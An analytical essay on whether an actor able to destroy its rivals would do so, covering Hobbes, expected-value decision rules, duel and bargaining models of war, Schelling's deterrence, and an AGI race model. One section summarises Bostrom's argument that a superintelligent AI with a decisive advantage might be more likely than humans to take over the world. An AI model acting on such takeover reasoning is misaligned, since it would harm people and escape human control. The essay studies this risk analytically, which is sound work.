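# Would an actor able to destroy its rivals do so? The game theory of unilateral power grabs

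## The argument that a certain winner would strike

An old argument in the theory of conflict holds that an actor certain of being able to eliminate every opponent can be expected to do so, because restraint would leave it with rivals who may later become dangerous. The actor may be a person, a faction, a state or a machine. Philosophers argued about this long before it became mostly a subject of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The argument is relevant to wars between states and to power grabs, in which one person or a small group tries to take power that all had shared, against the will of the others.

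The act is a first strike, an attack meant to remove a rival's power to harm the attacker before the rival acts. Strategists call such an attack preemptive if the attacker believes the rival is about to attack, and preventive if the attacker expects the rival to grow stronger later, even if the rival plans nothing now. The argument is about preventive attacks, since a rival that the actor can destroy at will is hardly a threat today.

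Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Rivals compete with the actor for things it wants.
2. Rivals may later gain the same weapon, or one as good.
3. An attempt to eliminate them now is certain to succeed.
4. Restraint therefore gives the actor less than striking does.
5. So an actor that chooses whatever gives it most will strike.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that the actor gains less from restraint than from striking, and the earlier premises do not establish this. The actor may do better by leaving its rivals alone if destroying them would harm it more than their competition and future threat combined, even when they are working on the same weapon and are defenceless for now. The conclusion also assumes that the actor is motivated to take the best option available, whatever kind of act it is.

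Some evidence suggests that rivals do catch up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared six technologies that great powers raced to develop in the twentieth century, including fission bombs, satellites and intercontinental missiles. The nearest follower took between roughly one and sixty months to catch up with the leader, often with help from espionage and published work. He chose races with a serious competitor, so the figures probably understate how long a lead can last when nobody is trying hard to close it.

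A threatened rival could promise never to build the weapon, or never to use it. This offer faces a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep its promise once it is stronger. Even if the rival is sincere today, the actor has to worry about what the rival will want when nothing forces it to keep its word.

### Gyges and Hobbes

An early version of the argument appears in Plato's *Republic*, where a character named Glaucon describes justice as a compromise. He claims that people most want to do wrong without being punished, and most fear being wronged without being able to retaliate. Most people can neither do the first nor avoid the second, so they agree on laws. A man able to resist such an agreement, he says, would be mad to accept it. Glaucon then tells of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, seduces the queen of Lydia,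 kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. If a just man and an unjust man each had such a ring, Glaucon argues, both would end up behaving the same way.

Glaucon does not believe this himself. Plato has him put the case as strongly as he can so that Socrates will refute it, and much of the dialogue attempts to do so. The two rings are a thought experiment, so the story is not evidence that a just man would steal. It isolates the effect of impunity. Gyges acts from appetite, and nothing suggests that he feared the king.

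Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that fear can drive people to conquer others. Chapter 13 starts from the premise that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Game theorists would now call the second method a coalition, in which two or more players pool their power against others, with or without a binding agreement. Equality leads to rivalry, and rivalry leads to distrust, which Hobbes calls "diffidence". He considers the most reasonable protection to be "anticipation", which means mastering other people by force or trickery until no remaining power is great enough to endanger oneself. He adds that some people conquer for pleasure, well beyond what their safety requires, and that this forces others, who would gladly live within modest bounds, to expand as well. An actor with no particular desire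 for power can therefore still have a preventive motive to seize it.

An overwhelming weapon removes the equality from which Hobbes began. If no plot or coalition can reach the holder, the fear that drives Hobbes's argument is no longer mutual, because the others still fear the holder but the holder fears only the future. Hobbes touches on this unequal case in the chapter *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, where he says that a man of "Power Irresistible" would have had no reason not to rule and defend everybody at his own discretion. The chapter is about God's right to rule, so this is more a claim about what such a man might justly do than a prediction of what he would do. Hobbes also has this man govern the others rather than kill them. The premises of the argument for striking support only stopping rivals from being rivals. Disarming or ruling them would achieve that as well as destroying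 them would, and might have fewer drawbacks.

### The decision rule

The choice can take the form of an inequality. Let p be the chance that a strike succeeds, W the value of winning, L the loss if the strike fails, c the cost of striking whatever the outcome, and V the value of peace. An actor that maximises expected value strikes if

pW − (1 − p)L − c > V.

Take W = 100, L = 200 and V = 60, in any unit that measures what the actor cares about.

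| Chance of success p | Cost c | Value of striking | Choice when V = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 100 − 0 − 10 = 90 | strike |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 − 20 − 10 = 60 | indifferent |
| 0.8 | 10 | 80 − 40 − 10 = 30 | refrain |
| 1.0 | 50 | 100 − 0 − 50 = 50 | refrain |

With the cost at 10, fairly small doubts about success can decide whether the actor strikes. The break-even chance of success is (V + L + c) / (W + L), which here is 270/300, or 0.9. If L rises to 1,000, the break-even chance climbs to about 0.97, and a doubt of three or four per cent is enough to prevent a strike. Deterrence works this way, by making the expected loss from an attack exceed the expected gain. It usually relies on a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. But however large L grows, the break-even chance stays below 1 as long as W is greater than V + c. The old argument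 is therefore right in one respect, since a threat that depends on the strike failing cannot deter an actor that knows it will succeed.

In the last row of the table, victory is also certain, but the actor does not strike. When p = 1, L drops out of the decision and the rule becomes W − c > V. A cost of 50 is then enough to make a guaranteed victory worth less than peace.

V already includes the prospect of a stronger rival. Suppose that lasting peace is worth 80 to the actor, that suffering a strike later would be worth −120, and that the chance of such a strike is one in ten. Then V = 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 120 = 60, the figure in the table. If the chance of a later strike rises to three in ten, V falls to 20, and the actor that declined a victory at a cost of 50 now takes it. The actor's choice changes when the chance reaches 15 per cent. The preventive argument therefore depends on how likely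 rivals are to get the weapon and then use it, not just on the possibility that they will one day have it. Two actors with identical arsenals can reasonably differ on that likelihood.

The rule also treats V as fixed, but rivals make choices too, based on what they expect the actor to do. A model that includes those choices is solved by finding an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

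### Reasons to hold back from a certain victory

In the fifth chapter of his book, Bostrom considers whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as superiority sufficient for complete world domination, would use it. Such a project could suppress its competitors and form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. That agency might be a tyranny or a democracy. The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* treats having the advantage and using it as separate premises, and Bostrom himself gives several reasons why a human organisation might have the advantage and not use it.

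People and states get diminishing returns from most resources. Bostrom observes that a person will not usually stake all her capital on an even chance of doubling it, and that a state will not usually risk all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of expanding it tenfold. Both bets break even on average. These examples are weaker evidence about an actor that is certain to win, because it would not be gambling. Diminishing returns would still apply to it, however. If it is already comfortable, it will put W not far above V, and a modest c will be enough to restrain it.

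Other actors do not maximise at all. Some settle for an outcome that is good enough. Some accept rules that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences, and Bostrom adds that people often seem to be acting out an identity or a social role. An official of this kind could agree with every number in the table above and still refuse to order the strike. This restraint does not depend on c or V, so changing the weapon would not affect it.

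Uncertainty can also deter an actor that is sure to win (p = 1), because it may have little idea what winning will be worth. Bostrom notes that revolutions that succeed in overthrowing the old order often fail to produce what their leaders promised. He expects this uncertainty to deter people most when the act is irreversible, breaks norms and has no precedent.

Another difficulty is that "the actor" is usually a group. Sixty of a hundred people who share power might be able to seize it and exclude the other forty. But thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could exclude the other fifteen. Each of the original hundred can foresee this, so each has a reason to uphold the norms that protect everyone, even if helpers are easy to find. For a member of the sixty, W is a share of the victory's value multiplied by the chance of surviving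 the next round, which may be much less than the victory is worth to the group.

The last factor is cost. Bostrom judges that even when America had a monopoly on atomic weapons after 1945, conquering the world by nuclear war would have had almost unthinkable moral, economic, political and human costs. But he also imagines a nation so far ahead that it could disarm all others at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost no damage to infrastructure or the environment. A first strike would then be "a lot more tempting". In the rule, c would be close to zero, and the old argument would regain most of its force.

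Bostrom is mainly concerned with a superintelligent artificial agent, one that far surpasses human beings in general intelligence, and he argues that these restraints might bind it less. Its goals need not have diminishing returns, it need not follow rules that limit maximising, and it might foresee the results of a takeover more clearly. A single unified agent also has no fellow conspirators to fear. Superior technology would make the attempt easier, but it would help a human holder equally. Most of these points establish only that an artificial agent could lack a human restraint, not that a given agent would. Bostrom concludes that such an agent would be more likely than a human holder to use its advantage, but he does not say how likely.

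### One holder and many

All of this concerns what a particular holder would do. When several actors have the weapon, the chance that at least one will strike grows with their number. If each of n holders strikes with chance q, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^n. If each holder is 99 per cent likely to refrain, the chance of a strike is about 10 per cent with ten holders, 63 per cent with a hundred and 95 per cent with three hundred. Evidence that most people show restraint is therefore a good guide to what a single holder would do, but a much weaker guide to whether anyone in a large group would strike.

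Bostrom made a similar distinction in a later paper on technologies that could devastate civilisation. His typology, reproduced in the forum post *The vulnerable world hypothesis by Bostrom*, has one category for "easy nukes", weapons so destructive and simple to use that the few people willing to cause ruin make catastrophe extremely likely. Another category, "safe first strike", covers powerful actors with an incentive to use their destructive power. According to another summary, *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, the incentive is that the striker no longer has to fear a strike and comes through relatively unscathed. These correspond to a low V and a low c. With easy nukes, the typical holder's calculation hardly matters, because the damage comes from people whose calculations are very unusual.

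The figure of 63 per cent depends heavily on the holders acting independently. If each of a hundred holders has a 1 per cent chance of striking, the chance of at least one strike could be anywhere from 1 per cent, when they all strike on the same occasions or not at all, to 100 per cent, when exactly one of them always strikes. Shared circumstances lower the chance of at least one strike. For example, if there is a one-in-ten chance of a crisis in which each holder strikes with chance 10 per cent, and nobody strikes otherwise, each holder's overall chance is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one strike is about 10 per cent. Holders also watch each other. Fear of a neighbour can raise q, and fear of the neighbour's reply can lower it, so q cannot stay fixed while n grows. The example is also in tension with the original premises, because if a hundred actors have the weapon, none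 of them is a certain winner unless its strike disarms the other ninety-nine at once.

Having more actors able to act alone can also make a harmful act more likely, even when none of them has bad motives. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider N agents who can each carry out an initiative alone and want to do so only if it would serve the common good. None knows its true value V* (a different quantity from the V of the decision rule). Each sees V* plus an independent random error, and acts if the sum is positive. When V* is negative, an agent gets the sign wrong with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, and the probability that at least one agent acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a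 lone agent acts mistakenly about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 per cent with four agents and 58 per cent with five. The outcome depends on the most optimistic agent's estimate, much as the bidder with the highest estimate tends to overpay at an auction.

The model gives the initiative the same value whoever carries it out, so it fits a holder who sincerely believes that striking first would spare the world something worse. It does not describe an ordinary power grab, because someone seizing power cares a great deal about who ends up with it. A self-interested holder is more like the bidder at the auction, but it can make the same kind of error. In the example above, a strike with a true success chance of 0.8 is a mistake, but a holder who believes the chance is 0.95 values the strike at 75 and goes ahead. The more holders there are, the more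 likely it is that at least one makes this error, even if all would refrain with accurate information.

An agent aware of the problem can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues propose that each agent assume all the others have decided against acting, since its own decision matters only in that case, and raise its threshold for acting accordingly. In their example, with normally distributed values and errors, the best threshold rises to 0.54 for two agents and to 1 for four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore objects to treating the curse as a flaw of agents in general. To make this correction, however, an agent must know roughly how many others there are and how they reason, which holders of a secret weapon may not know.

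Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a majority vote among those able to act. Rivals with different goals have little reason to accept the result, and even among well-meaning actors, a vote helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. If they all rely on the same faulty intelligence, an additional actor adds little to the danger, but the majority will also be wrong.

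## Two rivals, either of whom can remove the other

Under the decision rule, the rival could only wait. If both sides can strike, and both know it, each must also consider whether the other will strike first. In *The Instability of Power Sharing*, Brams and Kilgour (2007) make the strongest formal case for striking in that position. They treat two partners who have agreed to share power as duellists, with company mergers in mind as well as civil wars. They note that DaimlerChrysler and Citigroup both began as mergers of equals, and that in each case one of the principals soon ousted the other.

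### The duel

Two players, P and Q, hold assets worth 1 in total. P's share is a and Q's is 1 − a. Either may fire at the other. P's shot eliminates Q with probability p, and Q's shot eliminates P with probability q, where p and q are both strictly between 0 and 1. A player that eliminates the other and survives takes everything. If both survive, the shares stay as they were. Each player wants to maximize its expected share.

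Suppose P fires first. With chance p it hits and takes 1. If it misses, Q fires back, and a hit leaves P with nothing. Both miss with chance (1 − p)(1 − q), and P then still has a. P's expected share from firing first is therefore

p + a(1 − p)(1 − q).

If P expects Q to hold its fire, P does the same as long as a is at least this large. Rearranging gives the condition

p ≤ aq / (1 − a + aq).

Q's expected share from firing first is q + (1 − a)(1 − p)(1 − q), and the same steps show that Q holds its fire if

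p ≥ aq / ((1 − a)(1 − q)).

P refrains only if its own aim is poor enough, and Q refrains only if P's aim is good enough to make P's return shot a serious danger. The two fractions that set these limits on p have the same numerator, but the first denominator is larger by exactly q. The highest p at which P refrains is therefore always below the lowest p at which Q refrains, so the two conditions never hold together.

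With a = 0.6 and q = 0.2, P refrains if p is at most about 0.23 (0.12/0.52), while Q refrains if p is at least 0.375 (0.12/0.32).

| P's hit chance p | P's share from firing first (peace gives 0.6) | Q's share from firing first (peace gives 0.4) | Sum of the two | Who gains by firing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.584 | 0.456 | 1.04 | Q |
| 0.3 | 0.636 | 0.424 | 1.06 | both |
| 0.4 | 0.688 | 0.392 | 1.08 | P |

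Peace fails because the payoffs that P and Q each expect from shooting first always add up to 1 + pq, while they have only 1 to divide in peace. The extra pq comes from the cases in which both shots would have hit, because whoever fires first wins those.

In the first row, P would prefer to keep its 0.6, but it can work out that Q will fire because Q expects to gain. If Q fires first, P can expect only 0.544. Firing before Q raises that to 0.584, so P shoots preemptively. Brams and Kilgour conclude that both players will race to fire first, whatever their shares and however bad their aim.

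This result needs weaker premises than the old argument, because neither player is certain to succeed and neither expects the other to grow stronger. A certain winner is the extreme case. As p approaches 1, the value of firing first also approaches 1, which is more than any share P could hold under an agreement. However, the gains in the table are small. In the first row, Q risks elimination to raise its expected share from 0.4 to 0.456, and that gain assumes no penalty for shooting.

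### Repetition and damage

Repeated dealings often make cooperation possible between people who would cheat each other in a single encounter, because each can punish the other later. In Brams and Kilgour's second model, the players face the same choice in every period and value an asset received one period later at a fraction r of its present worth. If both hold their fire for ever, P's share is worth a/(1 − r). If P fires in every period and Q always fires back, the value E of P's prospects satisfies

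E = p/(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − q)(a + rE).

The first term is the whole stream of assets, which P gets if it hits. The second covers the case in which both survive, so P collects a for the period and faces the same duel again. When P compares E with a/(1 − r), r cancels out, so the condition for holding fire is the same as in the single duel, however patient P is.

The threat of later punishment adds no deterrence here, because Q already fires back in the single duel and an eliminated player cannot punish anyone. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, makes a similar point about two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back but prefer peace to an open gunfight. A strategy such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, cannot deter them from shooting if being cheated once may mean death. Brams and Kilgour consider only strategies that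 depend on the present situation, which excludes tit-for-tat. They argue that this does not matter, since a duel to the finish is a greater threat than tit-for-tat and still fails to keep the peace.

Their third model adds damage. Each exchange of fire that leaves both players alive reduces what they will hold afterwards to a fraction s of its former value. Brams and Kilgour call R = r(1 − s) the discounted damage, and P now holds its fire if

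a ≥ p + a(1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − R).

Q's condition changes in the same way. In the first row of the table, where p and q are both 0.2, both players refrain once R reaches about 0.22. Equal shares make peace possible for the widest range of hit chances. An arms-control agreement that lowers p and q also helps.

The prospect of damage does not restrain a player with good enough aim, however. In the condition for P, R reduces only the second term, so if p is greater than a, P fires even when R = 1 and a failed exchange would destroy everything. With equal shares, any hit chance above one half is enough. Damage occurs in this model only when both players survive, so a successful shooter takes over the assets intact. If a successful shot also destroyed a fraction D of the assets, a player with perfect aim and a share of 0.6 would refrain whenever D was greater than 0.4. Brams and Kilgour report that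 deterrence is more likely in another version, where players collect their payoffs only when play ends and failed shots reduce them. In that version, deterrence always works if the players have equal shares and fire simultaneously.

Brams and Kilgour suggest that the damage done by the American Civil War helps explain why nobody has seriously challenged the country's unity since, and that destruction in Lebanon and the former Yugoslavia made combatants there reluctant to resume fighting. These cases illustrate the model without testing it. They also mention Belgium and Switzerland, which have stayed together despite language differences, and call such successes "probably the exception" without counting successes or failures.

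### Taking by threat

The duellists can shoot or refrain, but they cannot bargain. P cannot demand a larger share in return for holding its fire, and Q cannot offer one. Fearon objects mainly that standard explanations of war leave out bargaining. Because fighting harms both sides, some settlement should exist that both prefer to it, and anyone who explains a war has to say why they did not reach one.

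In Fearon's model, states A and B dispute something worth 1, such as a territory. A wins a war with chance p, and war costs the two sides c_A and c_B. War is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. An agreement that gives A a share x is better for both than fighting if x lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100, who can instead each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any division that gives each more than $30.

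Now suppose one of them is certain to win. Fighting is worth $80 to the winner and −$20 to the loser, who would rather hand over the entire $100 than fight. Any transfer of more than $80 leaves both better off than fighting. If the winner can make a final demand, it gets everything, and if the loser makes the final offer, it keeps almost $20. Either way, the winner gets at least as much by threatening to fight as it would by fighting, and the loser survives.

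Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, states the result in terms of d, the fraction of the prize that fighting would destroy. A side that would win with probability p will settle for p(1 − d) of the prize. If its rival concedes exactly that much, the rival gets d more than it would by fighting, however large the concession. A rival that would be certain to lose a fight keeps d instead of nothing.

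The rival can make concessions that raise V, the value of peace in the decision rule, above W − c. This is a serious problem for the claim that restraint gives the actor less than striking does, because an actor that prefers a strike to the status quo may still prefer a settlement to a strike.

The duel leaves out the cost of fighting. If every exchange of fire costs each player 0.03 and both hit chances are 0.2, the combined cost of 0.06 exceeds the first-shot bonus pq, which is 0.04, and an equal division keeps both players from firing. The original division of 60 to 40 does not, because Q shoots as well as P and will not hold its fire for a share below about 0.47. Peace therefore requires that fighting be costly and that the shares reflect each side's power. Fearon's general condition has the same form. A settlement can hold only if attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by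 less than the two sides' combined costs. Brams and Kilgour's first two models set those costs at zero, so no settlement can hold in them.

A threat works only if the rival believes it. States have private information about their own strength and reasons to exaggerate it, so a rival has reason to doubt their claims. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had a fifty-fifty chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. Announcing this would not have convinced the Russians, and, as Fearon observes, explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. An actor whose superiority is secret may therefore have to fight for something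 it could have obtained by threat if its rival had known of that superiority.

Rivals may both prefer an alternative to war even when the prize, such as a throne, cannot be divided. If two claimants each have an even chance of winning a war, both would do better to toss a coin for the throne, which gives them the same odds without the destruction. Powell argues that the obstacle is that nobody can hold the loser of the toss to the result, so the loser could still go to war.

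The bargaining model also treats each side as a single actor with a single interest. Powell shows how this assumption can fail when two factions compete for control of the attacking state and winning a war would help the rulers stay in power. Suppose the ruling faction receives four-fifths of whatever the state has and the other faction one-fifth. The rulers have an even chance of keeping power if they settle and a 90 per cent chance if they win a war. War is certain to succeed but would destroy a fifth of the prize. If the rival state surrenders the whole prize without a fight, the rulers can expect 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If they fight, they can expect 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 0.59. No concession can therefore stop them, although their state as a whole would be better off without the war. The other faction could gain by promising the rulers a larger share if it came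 to power, but the rulers have no reason to believe it would keep the promise.

Powell also doubts that war comes mainly from lack of information. If it did, a state that learned exactly what its adversary wanted would always make the necessary concession, however large. Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure of his aims, as it was for much of the 1930s, but grew less willing to satisfy him as those aims became clearer. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. Some adversaries would fight even with full information, and Powell attributes such cases to the commitment problem.

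### An advantage that is about to expire

A settlement has to last, and an actor that is certain to win now can extract almost anything from its rival, but a rival that will be stronger later can then stop paying. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides know this in advance, so the commitment problem affects promises of payment as much as promises about weapons.

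*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reduces this to a two-stage game. In each stage, a rising side and a declining side divide a prize worth 1. The rising side makes an offer, and the declining side accepts it or fights. If it fights, the winner takes both prizes, including any already divided in an earlier stage, and each side pays a cost C, which is less than 1. P here means the declining side's present chance of winning, not a player. P is above one half in the first stage, but the declining side's chance falls below one half by the second.

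The solution starts from the end. In the second stage, the declining side's chance of winning is less than one half, so fighting for both prizes is worth less than 1 to it. The rising side needs to bring the declining side's total only up to that amount, and if the first offer was already large enough, it offers nothing more. The most that the declining side can get from peace is therefore 1, the whole of the first prize. Fighting in the first stage is worth 2P − C. So it fights at once if

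2P − C > 1.

| Present chance of winning P | Cost C | Value of fighting now, 2P − C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 | war |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | peace |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.7 | war |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | war |

When P = 0.8 and C = 0.7, the rising side offers 0.9 in the first stage and nothing in the second, and the declining side accepts. When C = 0.3, the declining side expects 1.3 from war, so it fights even if offered the whole first-stage prize of 1. War leaves the rising side with an expected 0.1 and destroys 0.6 of the 2 that they could have shared. If the rising side could commit to handing over 1 now and 0.3 later, the declining side would do as well as by fighting, and the rising side would keep 0.7.

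Abbink and colleagues assume that P is below 1, so the certain winner is the limiting case. When P reaches 1, the value of fighting becomes 2 − C, which is greater than 1 for every cost the model allows. If the cost could be 1.2, a certain winner would get only 0.8 from fighting and would prefer to take the first prize in peace. When Abbink and colleagues ran the game in a laboratory, the declining side attacked in the first stage in only 57 per cent of the rounds in which the theory predicts it always will.

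If the stronger side's advantage were permanent, it could make the same threat in both stages. With P = 0.8 and C = 0.3 in each stage, the weaker side can give up the whole first prize and promise another 0.3 from the second. It will keep that promise, because otherwise the stronger side would fight, leaving the weaker side with an expected 0.1 instead of 0.7. A side certain to win in both stages could collect 2 − C in the same way. The old argument is therefore strongest when the actor's advantage is about to expire, since an actor that expects to stay ahead permanently can keep taking what it wants by threat.

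In a version of Fearon's model that continues indefinitely, Powell finds that a patient state attacks if its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than d/(1 − d), where d is again the fraction that war destroys. If the state is certain to win now, its rival's chance starts at zero. The state then attacks if it expects that chance to jump above 0.25 when war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, or above 0.5 when war would destroy a third. If war would destroy half or more, no rise is large enough. Powell describes the dangerous shifts as large and rapid. A slower shift gives the declining side more good years before its position worsens, but the total loss matters more than the pace if that side values the distant future almost as much as the present.

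The race to fire first follows the same logic. A player that holds its fire gives the other a chance to shoot first. Powell treats this as a sudden shift of power to the opponent, and Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) also describe it as equivalent to a large, rapid shift. In the duel, the advantage expires as soon as the other player can fire. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 held extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He thinks it more likely that such advantages leave fewer workable settlements and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

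In Fearon's account, a declining side can have reason to fight even if it does not fear a later attack. War would still harm the rival once it is stronger, so the rival may never start one. But the rival could demand more, and the declining side fights now to avoid having to accept worse terms later. This motive is broader than the one in the old argument, which was the fear that a rival might get the weapon and use it.

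Before 1914, German leaders worried that Russia's growing military power would let it threaten Austrian interests in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint there, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon concludes that the preventive motive, to fight before Russia grew stronger, made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he does not think it produced the war alone. They seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

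Even permanent superiority may not keep the peace if it is expensive to maintain. Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, lists "costs of peace" as a separate reason why rational actors fight, and Powell includes them in a model where states must pay for their armed forces. If two patient states together spend 15 per cent of their resources on arms every year, and a war would permanently destroy 10 per cent, at least one of them does better by fighting. President Eisenhower considered this possibility in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He apparently believed the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but feared the cost of doing so indefinitely would lead to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the country would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment.

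A threatened rival can also try to stop the shift in power. Fearon points out that a rising state may have reason to give away or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack, and he interprets the old European practice of territorial compensation this way. The certain winner could therefore demand disarmament instead of tribute. Such demands often fail because giving up a source of power invites further demands. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. But a rival that is certain to lose gives up only the hope of catching up, since its weapons do not protect it anyway, so it should accept disarmament if the alternative is destruction. Whether the winner accepts depends on whether it can verify that the rival has disarmed and prevent it from rearming,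 which is hard if the rival's scientists already know how to build the weapon.

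## How retaliation and unknown parties change the decision

A duellist gains by shooting first because a hit stops the other from shooting back. If the victim could still return fire accurately, shooting first would gain very little. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, applied this idea to nuclear weapons, starting from the danger that two sides may attack each other even though neither wants a fight.

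### The householder and the burglar

In Schelling's example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. He may also think the householder expects this, which makes the householder seem more dangerous, and the householder can reason the same way. Either may then shoot first, even though the other meant no harm.

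Schelling asked whether this could happen to people who calculate correctly. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, falling victim to one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Neither side has a reason to attack an opponent it trusts. He then gave each side a known chance P of attacking anyway, through madness or accident. Attacking is now worth 0.5(1 − P), and holding back is worth (1 − P) − 0.5P. Holding back is better when P is 0.2 (0.7 against 0.4), and attacking is better when P is 0.8 (0.1 against −0.2). The two options are equal at P = 0.5, or in general at P = 1 − h, where h is the value of a successful surprise attack.

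He found no gradual spiral of fear. If P is below the limit for both sides, each can see the other has no reason to shoot in self-defence, so fear of the other's fear gives neither a reason to attack. If P is above the limit for one side, the other attacks it, and the first side foresees this and attacks too. These results depend on h being less than 1. If victory is worth more than peace, as it is to a duellist who takes everything by hitting his opponent, it is not safe to leave even a perfectly sane opponent alone.

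A spiral can develop if fear makes people, or governments that rely on imperfect warning systems, more likely to attack by mistake. Radar operators who want to miss fewer real attacks have to accept more false alarms, and a false alarm may lead their own side to launch. If one side makes its system more sensitive, the other has more to fear and may do the same. Both can end up in greater danger than if they had left their systems alone. In the symmetrical version of Schelling's model, where a successful surprise attack is worth less than peace, two sides that had to use identical systems would do best with no warning system at all.

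### Protecting the power to strike back

A second-strike capability removes the motive to shoot first on both sides. The attacker cannot escape retaliation by surprising its victim, and the potential victim can wait to see whether an alarm is real because it will still be able to retaliate. Schelling therefore considered a balance stable only if each side could destroy the other no matter who struck first. Gunfighters in the Old West lacked this stability because either could kill the other by shooting first, so each could claim that he had to kill in self-defence.

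A missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles gives its owner a reason to strike first, but one that can hit only cities does not. Schelling thought that each side should want the other's missile submarines to be hard to find, since a rival confident that its missiles would survive an attack has less reason to attack first. He compared the arrangement to an exchange of hostages, with each side's population in the other's power.

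Larger arsenals can also be safer. Suppose one side needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate effectively, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the defender has 200 missiles, the attacker must fire a little over 200 to leave fewer than 100. If the defender has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. These figures assume that the attacker fires everything together, or at least cannot see which targets it has already hit. If it could see, it would need far fewer missiles.

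Destroying all of a rival's weapons is harder than destroying any one of them. If a rival has 100 weapons and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently, the chance of destroying them all is only about 37 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, the attacker needs about a 99.9 per cent chance against each. A method that disabled the whole arsenal at once, such as an attack on its command system, would not depend on many separate successes, but if it failed, the rival would still have the whole arsenal.

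### How large the prize must be

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for how much retaliation deters. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the rival, I the cost of striking and D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. Tan sets the value of waiting at zero, so striking pays only if the prize W satisfies

W > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

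This is the earlier decision rule with V = 0 and different letters. With I = 10 and D = 500, the required prize falls quickly as π rises. The last column adds the value of peace from the earlier examples, V = 60.

| Chance of disarming the rival, π | Expected damage from retaliation | Prize needed if peace is worth 0 | Prize needed if peace is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 520 | 640 |
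| 0.9 | 50 | 67 | 133 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 15 | 76 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 70 |

Deterrence weakens steadily as π rises and disappears when π reaches 1. More destructive weapons do not make up for this. Doubling D to 1,000 raises the required prize from 520 to 1,020 when π is 0.5, but only from 67 to 122 when π is 0.9. A threatened state therefore gains more by hiding or protecting its weapons than by making them more destructive.

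The formula treats retaliation as all or nothing. A strike that destroys 99 of 100 weapons fails to disarm the rival, but the damage from the remaining weapon may be far below D. Whether that weapon deters the attacker depends on what the attacker stands to win.

### A race without retaliation

Tan derived this threshold to contrast with a race between two states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform every cognitive task people can. He argues that such a race has no credible second strike. If the winner's system is aligned, meaning it pursues the goals its makers intended, the winner dominates the loser completely. If it is misaligned, both states suffer the same catastrophe.

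In this part of the model, π is the chance that the system is aligned and D is the cost of catastrophe to each side. S is the share of the prize that goes to the follower, the side that did not deploy first. The leader expects (1 − S)πW − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower expects SπW − (1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same in both, so it cancels, and leading is better than following if

W > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

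With I = 10, D = 500, π = 0.5 and S = 0, a player prefers leading to following once the prize exceeds 20, but deploying has a positive expected value only when the prize exceeds 520. Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region", where each player deploys at an expected loss because it expects to lose more by following. Raising D to 5,000 leaves the lower limit at 20 and raises the upper limit to 5,020.

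The cancellation depends on the rival deploying if the player waits. Suppose instead that the rival would deploy with probability r, and that nothing happens if neither does. Waiting then exposes the player to only a fraction r of the expected catastrophe, and with S = 0 the condition becomes

W > (I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D) / π.

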